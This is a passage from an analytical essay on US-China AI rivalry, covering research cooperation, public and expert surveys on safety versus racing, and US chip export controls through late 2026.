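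Companies in friendly countries can also suffer from measures aimed at China. US chip rules from November 2026 require licenses for shipments to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil but exempt US-based companies operating there, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

### Cooperation

Many American companies treat Chinese models as useful products. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA* reports a statement by China's Commerce Ministry that nearly 200 American startups have asked the US administration not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The ministry had an obvious interest in citing the request. The startups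 feared that a ban would make them less competitive, so commercial competition gave them a reason to work with Chinese developers.

American and Chinese researchers also continue to write papers together. Wired examined 5,290 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 141 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The share was about 3 percent in both years, so joint work changed little after DeepSeek released R1. That share is small, however, and the researchers submitted the 2025 papers before most of the distillation dispute.

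Some of the contact is about safety. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several limits that no AI system should cross, including that none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The scientists could not bind companies or governments, but they showed that people on both sides could agree on which dangers to avoid.

The distillation dispute is making this kind of cooperation harder for companies. The Insider reports that since April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used the Frontier Model Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. The Forum is the safety group that Paul Triolo wants Chinese companies to join. If the accusations are true, the American companies have good reason to defend themselves together, but they are now doing so in the group where they might have discussed safety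 with Chinese developers.

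## What surveys of the public and of experts show

Recent polls suggest that most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but choose safety over leading when they have to pick. Politicians who cite China as a reason not to slow AI down may assume instead that voters want to win above all. An ordinary poll can't show whether rivalry changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers have to give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers.

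### An experiment with arms-race messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this for their 2019 report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. According to its chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all 2,000 American respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more. The others also read one of three messages:

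- The nationalist message argued for much more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's program to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they couldn't control. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
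- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who thought AI could be a disaster for civilization or, with proper management, do good for the whole world.

Respondents then rated two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. These results come from the report's *Appendix B*, and the averages exclude people who answered "don't know".

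| Message | Agree with investing | Average score | Agree with cooperating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War risk | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, and only on support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that it reduced agreement by 27 percent, but the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. The 27 percent is probably the relative fall in the average score, which is about 30 percent when calculated from the table.

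Even this effect may be due to chance. The common-humanity message contained the same warning word for word, yet it left support for military investment almost unchanged. Either Musk's talk of a world war made the difference or the result is a fluke. Three messages and two statements allow six comparisons. If none of the messages had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold would be

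1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%

The nationalist message did not make people more supportive of military AI. This is some evidence that talk of a race doesn't easily make the public more aggressive, but the people who read no message had also just learned that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tests whether one more argument sways people who have already heard about the race. Measuring the effect of the race narrative itself would have required a group that read about AI without any mention of China.

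Many respondents wanted both policies. Among respondents who were shown no message, 78 percent of those who took a side favored more military investment and 76 percent favored cooperation. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people who want to keep up with China do not necessarily oppose working with it. Their views might change if they were told that one policy may get in the way of the other.

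### Safety and innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people pairs of imaginary AI regulations and asked them to choose between the two in each pair. The regulations varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the regulations could differ in several ways at once, this method, a conjoint experiment, can estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

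Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals that put it first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent of the time. These figures understate the preference for safety if both proposals in some pairs put the same goal first. If half the pairs were like this, people chose safety about 62 percent of the time when one proposal put safety first and the other put innovation first.

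The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and more modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If rivalry with China had made the American public much less interested in safety, Americans should have cared less about it than Germans or Britons, and there is little sign of that. Rivalry could explain China's weaker preference, but Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the preference is weaker in both China and India because people there hope AI will bring economic growth. Rivalry at the AI frontier would explain only the Chinese result.

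Rivalry may have more influence on who people think should make the rules. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where people's views reflect their country's competitive position. That reading is plausible, but the sample includes only two leading AI powers, so the pattern could also be explained by something else China and the United States have in common, such as a dislike of outside rules on any subject that people in very powerful countries might share.

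Respondents with high incomes, a good education, and managerial or professional jobs also favored safety less strongly than other respondents. This group more closely resembles the people who run AI companies and write policy, so surveys of the public may overstate how much caution to expect from executives and policymakers.

### Distrust of rivals and support for military AI

People who dislike risk do not always want less AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. These ranged from helping officers make decisions to killing without human approval, which was the least popular in every country.

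People who saw AI as risky were somewhat more supportive of its military use, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues expected. They suggest that some respondents consider military AI dangerous but necessary. Someone who fears what an enemy could do with AI may want their own army to have it too, which is how a security dilemma begins.

Support also varied with foreign policy views. It was higher among people who were more willing to use military force, among Europeans who distrusted Russia, and among Britons and Americans who trusted the United States. Europeans' distrust of Russia probably reflects ordinary security competition and concern about its army rather than an AI race. General opinions about the benefits of AI predicted support better than any of these attitudes, but a survey taken at one time can't show which opinion led to which.

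### How wording changes American answers

Two polls of Americans in mid-September 2026 seemed to conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that when a Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73 percent said it was more important for the country to ensure that AI is "developed safely and responsibly", and 23 percent said it was more important "to stay ahead of the rest of the world".

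These answers are compatible, because a person can want to beat China and still care more about safety. CBS News also found that people would rather slow AI down than stop it completely, which very few wanted. A politician could claim public support for either speed or caution by quoting only one of the two polls.

AP-NORC asked about each goal separately in a poll from October 2026. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did, but about half of Republicans also thought AI was developing too fast.

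Poll results also depend on how pollsters group the answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of Americans rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, where 6 is just above the middle of the scale, and that 45 percent chose 9 or 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important, for a total of 77 percent. The two surveys probably found similar opinions, even though RAND's 72 percent is much higher than Pew's 43 percent.

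Some poll questions make one answer much more attractive. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI. TIME reports that 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. The question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so even someone who cared only about defeating China had a reason to choose it. The institute also asked voters to choose between using the American lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system and racing to gain a decisive advantage over China. Fifty percent supported the cautious option and 23 percent supported racing.

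Mentioning foreign rivals in a survey question may not change the answers much. A 2025 Axios Harris poll, which mentioned no foreign competitor, asked whether companies should get AI right even if this slowed them down, or move fast and accept mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that people preferred the slower approach by 77 to 23 percent. The Reuters/Ipsos split was almost the same, at 73 to 23, although that question mentioned the rest of the world. This is a weak comparison, because the polls were more than a year apart and one asked about companies while the other asked about the country. Asking half the people in a single survey about safety alone, and the other half about safety and China, would be a much better test.

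The Reuters/Ipsos question also doesn't specify how much of its lead the country would lose by being cautious, which makes it easy to say that safety matters more than leadership. A voter might accept a two-month delay that leaves the United States ahead but reject an eight-month delay that lets China overtake it. The cooperation statement in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment was closer to a real decision because it mentioned giving up American advantages, though it didn't specify which ones.

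### Do people who think they are losing want to go faster?

American voters are poorly placed to judge how much of an AI lead the United States has to lose. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 36 percent thought China was ahead in developing AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Another 18 percent considered them about equal, and a third weren't sure. On the harder tests, American models were about half a year ahead. The same misperception appeared in Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey, in which 53 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those asked about the United States.

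Pew's figures suggest that, at least for large groups, people who think the United States is behind care less about catching up than others do. They would care most if they reasoned like the countries in several race models, which have more reason to take risks when they are behind.

| Group | Think the US is ahead | Think China is ahead | Call US leadership extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|
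| Men | 18% | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 7% | 41% | 36% |
| Republicans | 17% | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats | 9% | 43% | 34% |

Groups more pessimistic about the American position care less about leading. Perhaps people who value leadership like to believe their country has it. But group averages can hide a different pattern among individuals, and people can want to lead without wanting to skip safety tests.

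President Trump's argument that limits on AI would put the United States behind China has not persuaded most voters, even in his own party. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Congress had still not agreed on any such law. Public opinion is therefore a poor guide to what Washington will do, and voters' fear of China can't be the main reason it hasn't acted.

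### China and Chinese products

RAND tried to find out whether Americans worry about China or about AI. People who knew more about AI placed more importance on American leadership in AI than others did, but they were about as worried as others about possible Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that this worry comes from broader views of competition with China. If so, the worry is closer to ordinary security competition than to a race effect. But the conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because people can fear what a hostile government could do with powerful AI without knowing ChatGPT well.

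Worry about China doesn't stop people from using Chinese companies' products. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's American stores in January 2025, a few months before RAND found that 72 percent of Americans rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more. Some people may have downloaded the app out of curiosity, and they may not be the same people who were worried. Still, a poll about China doesn't measure Americans' hostility to DeepSeek, let alone to its engineers.

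Many people seem to see China as both a useful trading partner and a worrying leader in AI. In a May 2026 survey by American Compass (2026), an advocacy group, 59 percent of Americans said that 25 years of free trade and close economic ties with China had been good for their country.

### What Chinese respondents say

Surveys in China have found a good deal of optimism about AI. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities about its risks, and 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Students at China's two leading universities may share some of the views of its future engineers and officials, but their answers are weak evidence of opinion in the country as a whole.

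Chinese respondents also express great confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study in which 86 percent of them trusted it to do so, compared with 49 percent of Americans. Part of that difference may be real, since Beijing moved early to regulate algorithms. But some Chinese respondents may overstate their trust, because answering no means criticizing the authorities to a stranger without being sure that the answer will stay private.

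Other answers are probably more reliable. The Chinese government says it wants both safety and innovation, so Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents had no obvious officially approved answer when they chose between the two. The same is roughly true of the choice between national and international rules, because the government calls for global cooperation on AI but also defends its own authority. The respondents' preference for government over company control is harder to interpret because it matches official policy. The sample of 2,036 people reflected the population's age, gender and education, but it may have missed people who rarely answer surveys, such as poorer villagers.

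None of these answers shows whether people in China would give up safety to overtake the United States. Someone could just as well prefer innovation because they want better hospitals, with no interest in what American companies are doing.

### What experts think

Zhang and Dafoe also asked the American public how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 AI-related problems, on a scale from 0 to 3. Preventing a US-China arms race scored 2.52, according to the report's *Appendix C*. In a survey published in 2021, machine learning researchers gave the same issue an average of 1.77, slightly below "somewhat important".

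The public was not especially worried about an arms race, though. It rated all 13 problems between 2.47 and 2.62, and the arms race tied for tenth place. Part of the gap may arise because the public gives high scores to any problem a survey describes as serious. A high score also meant that people wanted to prevent an arms race, not win one. The researchers answered before ChatGPT existed and before the United States restricted chip sales to China, so their views may have changed a lot since.

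A much more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), places competition among the most severe AI risks. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5, each judging only those in their own field. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

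The experts thought that practical, cost-effective efforts by governments and companies would lower this estimate to 7 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that high risks have more room to fall. But the estimate for competition fell by more than half, while those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, which started higher, fell by a little over two fifths. The experts therefore seem to consider competition unusually easy to manage, although they may have had very different measures in mind, such as a safety law for American companies or a treaty with China.

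When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most common choices. It may have seemed less alarming because it causes harm through other risks, for example when a rushed company releases a model that helps someone build a weapon. Specialists in competition may also rate it as more serious than other experts do. Many of the paper's coauthors took part as experts, and the coauthors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and The Anh Han, who have both written about AI races. The ratings are therefore not fully independent of the arguments and models they seem to support.

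The study also can't separate state rivalry from commercial competition, because it defined the risk as competition between "AI developers or state-like actors" for strategic or economic advantage. An expert who believes the only race is between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could give the risk the same score as one who fears a race between the United States and China.

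## Export controls and the separation of the American and Chinese AI industries

Export controls are the strongest measure the United States has taken to slow Chinese AI, and people disagree about whether they ease or intensify the race. Supporters think the controls extend the American lead and so give American developers less reason to hurry. Critics think they convince Beijing that the United States wants to hold China down. In their view, China responds by building its own chips, retaliating and becoming more determined to win, which puts more pressure on both sides. Both views could be partly right, because the controls can slow Chinese developers and also anger the Chinese government.

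### What the rules cover

The current controls began on October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Commerce Department's export rules. According to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the first rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and some chipmaking equipment. Companies needed a license to sell these products to China, and officials normally refused one for the most powerful chips.

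The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Its aims had widened by December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's summary, describes that month's rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Delaying a whole country's AI goes beyond the ordinary security competition of keeping chips from its army and is closer to an attempt to stay ahead. However, BIS considered advanced Chinese AI a security risk in itself.

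BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP), the product of those two numbers, is about 15,800. The 2022 rule blocked chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection-speed test, so the H800 needed a license too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400. It was poor for training large models, but its fast memory made it good at running trained ones.

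In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close more gaps. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made chip factories check more carefully whom they were supplying. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips most of them could buy. It also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

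### Two reversals and a new rule

President Trump tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration required a license for the H20, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. By July the administration had promised to grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China.

In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026. Exports could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the chips incurred a 25 percent tariff on the way to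 China.

Few of these chips reached mainland China at first. A congressional committee found that the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026). But in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing was partly responsible. When ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, they had to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. By then Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related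 chips in one quarter and had stopped shipping them without explaining why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and in mid-November BIS moved to stop this. Under the new rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives a Chinese-owned company access to a total TPP of more than 12 million. For H100s, that comes to

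12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

which agrees with the figure of about 750 chips in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already rent out more have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or stop. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its restriction on model weights.

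As of December 2026, a Chinese company can apparently still apply to buy H200s, but companies that supply or rent large numbers of them to it abroad need a license. The legal basis for the new rule is uncertain. BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it the power to control such sales.

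### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese developers often say they lack chips. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, said serving customers used up most of his company's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20 percent.

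Executives may exaggerate shortages to win subsidies or an end to the controls, but investors seem to believe their claims. The day after the November rule came out, Z.ai's shares fell 6.8 percent, while shares of Semiconductor Manufacturing International, a leading Chinese chipmaker, rose as much as 9 percent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI companies and help Chinese chipmakers, which fits both accounts of the controls.

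Smuggling is further evidence of a shortage, because few people would pay smugglers for chips they could easily buy at home. On December 8, 2025, the same day Trump announced the H200 sales, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Houston company and its owner in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Since 2024, American authorities have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to deny that smugglers were getting chips into China. In December 2026 he acknowledged to lawmakers that some American AI chips had been diverted there, according to Representative Gregory Meeks in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

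Even licensed chips may reach buyers the controls are meant to exclude. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation that found an empty building at the address of New Matrix, an approved buyer.

The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented abroad provide 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Before the new rule, the institute expected that share to reach nearly a third by the end of 2027, with smuggled chips providing another 7 percent.

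Scott Alexander's rough conversion, in which ten times the computing power is worth one to two years, gives some idea of what this means for the lag. If China lost 24 percent of its computing power and replaced none of it, the loss would be worth

log(1/0.76) / log(10) ≈ 0.12

of one to two years, or about six weeks to three months. Losing 40 percent would cost about three to five months. Added to the present lag of about half a year, this is in line with the nine months that Tom's Hardware projects. But the leading Chinese laboratories may rent a larger or smaller share than the industry as a whole, and officials might not enforce the rule well.

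Chinese factories could replace some of the lost chips. In June 2025, Kessler, who runs the export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His estimate is old, and his job gives him a reason to think the controls work. The limits on chipmaking machines probably matter a great deal, because without them a ban on chips would mainly give Chinese factories more customers.

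### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

DeepSeek's R1 model seemed to prove that the export controls had failed. Investors had assumed that a leading model required huge numbers of the best chips, and DeepSeek appeared to have built one for a few million dollars. On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

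The famous figure of $5.576 million is DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of the final training of V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

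DeepSeek was also using chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules, issued in 2022. R1 therefore showed that those rules had a large loophole, which BIS had already closed, and that good engineers could do a lot with somewhat weaker hardware. It did not show how well a Chinese company could do without such chips.

The low cost of DeepSeek's model was also less surprising than it looked. Dario Amodei argued at the time that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million would cost about $9.5 million ten months later, and a somewhat weaker one would cost less. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and favors export controls, but other developers had also been cutting their costs quickly. Efficient methods also don't make chips less valuable, because a laboratory with the same methods and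 ten times as many chips can still do more.

### Why the lag cannot settle the matter

If the controls worked, Chinese models should have fallen further behind after 2022. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months covers only the period since 2023, so it can't show what happened before. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, and Huawei and its partners presented PanGu-α, a Chinese model of similar size, 11 months later. That comparison suggests the lag has shrunk under the controls, but size is a poor guide to ability, and a single pair of models proves little.

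A better record would still not show what the lag would have been without controls. If the lag had been seven months all along, the controls might have done nothing, or they might have added six months while distillation and better methods took six months off. ChinaTalk's estimate that distillation recovers about half of a 13-month lag is closer to the second possibility. Controls also take effect slowly, since companies can keep using their existing chips for years. The lag of the best model also doesn't measure how many customers a company can serve, which a chip shortage may affect most.

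People care about China's lag as a clue to how much pressure developers feel, but knowing how export controls affect the lag would not settle that question either. American companies compete so closely with each other that adding three months to China's lag may not change their release dates, although it could make it harder for politicians to cite China as a reason not to regulate. Chinese leaders might respond to the same three months by accepting more risk to catch up, or by giving up on the frontier and concentrating on factories.

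### Retaliation and self-reliance

China retaliated most clearly in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after BIS announced its new rules. Manufacturers use these materials in chips, satellites and weapons, and China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

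China's limits on rare earths are weaker evidence. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) links the April 2025 limits to Trump's tariffs, which had little to do with AI. Beijing widened the limits that October, ten days after BIS extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, so this step looks more like a reply to export controls. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to a truce, and China suspended most of the restrictions. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology limits and China kept exporting the minerals.

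The November 2026 rule tested that bargain. China's Foreign Ministry called it "economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet a week later Beijing extended the suspension of the minerals ban to January 27, 2027, keeping in place only the part that covers American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests that Beijing saw divisions in the American government and wanted to preserve its relationship with Trump. The episode shows that China doesn't retaliate automatically, though it may still do so when the trade truce expires in January.

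Retaliation of this kind is different from risk-taking. A gallium shortage doesn't in itself cause developers to shorten their safety tests. It could do so indirectly, by convincing leaders in either country that they must not depend on the other or lose to it, but there is little direct evidence that this has happened.

China's drive for self-reliance predates the controls. Beijing set up a large state investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first rule. The controls probably strengthened that drive by making the danger of relying on American suppliers obvious. Beijing is now keeping hundreds of thousands of H200s out of the mainland so that companies buy Chinese chips, even though this slows Chinese AI for now. A government desperate to win the AI race within a year or two would take the H200s, so Beijing seems more worried about depending on the United States for decades.

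### Who gains from the controls

Huang argues that a complete ban would push China to develop its own chips and weaken American influence, though he accepts some limits for national security. Nvidia has a financial interest in avoiding a ban, since he has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. The November rule also threatens Nvidia's sales outside China. Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia stopped delivering advanced chips to four Southeast Asian countries after the rule came out.

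Amodei predicts the opposite. He wrote in January that selling chips to China would boost its domestic industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The evidence favors Huang on this narrow point. Chinese chipmakers' shares rose when the rules became stricter, and Beijing has kept Nvidia's chips out to help local suppliers. But Huang's broader conclusion doesn't follow, because China's AI developers could lose more from the controls than its chipmakers gain.

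Besides holding back Anthropic's cheaper competitors, strict controls could make more chips available to Anthropic. Mint notes that American companies might get the chips in Southeast Asia that Chinese customers have to give up.

Officials disagree about the controls. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that limits on chipmaking equipment were crucial to the American technological edge, while Kessler defended the H200 sales as good for the American technology industry. The government also had a financial interest in the H200 sales because it collected a quarter of their value as a tariff. Lawmakers have asked about a reported $25 million donation from Nvidia toward Trump's White House ballroom, which Huang said the White House had requested. The tariff and the reported donation make it harder to see the policy as purely a judgment about security, though they don't prove that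 money decided it.

### Why sell chips to a rival?

In about six months, Washington approved the sale of roughly 1,200 times as many chips to Chinese companies as they can now rent from one data center without triggering the new license requirement. A government that believed second place was worthless would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, through Nvidia, suggested changes to the conditions of sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites unnamed sources who said that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

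One answer from people who think Washington is racing is that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and the administration never approved sales of the newer Blackwell line. Selling older chips could keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology while the United States stays ahead. This strategy is reasonable in a contest for customers, but it makes little sense if a small gain for China could decide who dominates the world.

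A more convincing answer is that China forced the sale. American factories and weapons makers need Chinese minerals, and Trump approved the H200 soon after the truce that restored the supply. Even a state determined to win the AI race might give up some chips to get minerals such as gallium. But in that case Washington was weighing its lead in AI against trade and military supplies, as states do in ordinary security competition.

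Treating Washington as one actor is also misleading. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Trump approved curbs on chip sales three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled. When the November rule finally appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to announce its own rule. The rule came out days after Huang temporarily lost his job in a scandal. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* says Beijing had expected tougher rules since then, because he had been the industry's most prominent opponent of controls. Some officials may well think they are in an all-out race, but they did not control the policy for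 most of 2026.

### Separation beyond chips

Investment between the two countries' AI industries faces new limits. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and have required them to report investments in companies whose models used more than 10^23. A common approximation puts the number of training operations at six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses for each piece of text) times the number of text fragments it trains on. For DeepSeek's V3 this gives

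6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

or about a third of the limit. On size alone, an American could therefore have invested in the company that shocked Wall Street, as long as the Treasury heard about it. Larger models will exceed the limit. Beijing has restricted deals from its side too, as its review of Meta's purchase of Manus shows.

The American and Chinese AI industries have separated less in personnel than in investment. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Joint American-Chinese research also continues, and accounts for about 3 percent of papers at the NeurIPS conference. But China depends less than it used to on people trained abroad. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had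 studied and worked only in China.

Open-weight models move almost freely between the two countries, but mostly from China to the United States. American startups build products on Qwen and DeepSeek, while the best American models are closed to Chinese companies. American chip controls may have helped to spread Chinese models, because a company that can't get enough chips to serve customers around the world can still give its model away for them to run on their own machines. Chinese companies also release models to win users and attract staff.

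### What contact is left

Technical knowledge about safety doesn't depend much on trade in chips. Researchers in Beijing can read American papers on how to test a model, and Americans can download Chinese models and examine them. But companies don't publish some information, such as details of a near-accident or a method that could help an attacker. People usually share this information only with someone they know and trust, so the loss of joint projects and visits limits it more than the loss of chip sales.

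The new rule didn't end official contact. American and Chinese officials planned their first AI safety dialogue for around the time of the November summit, although The Straits Times warned that the chip dispute might affect it. According to the Chinese account of the summit, both leaders promised more cooperation on AI. But Chinese officials who want to work with Americans on safety now have to explain why they trust a government that restricted their companies days before its president arrived.

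A shortage of chips might also affect safety inside Chinese laboratories. If serving customers takes most of a company's computing power, as Lin said of Alibaba, safety tests and research must share the rest, and the company might cut the tests first. But the shortage might also lead it to train fewer dangerous models, and no public evidence shows which effect is larger.

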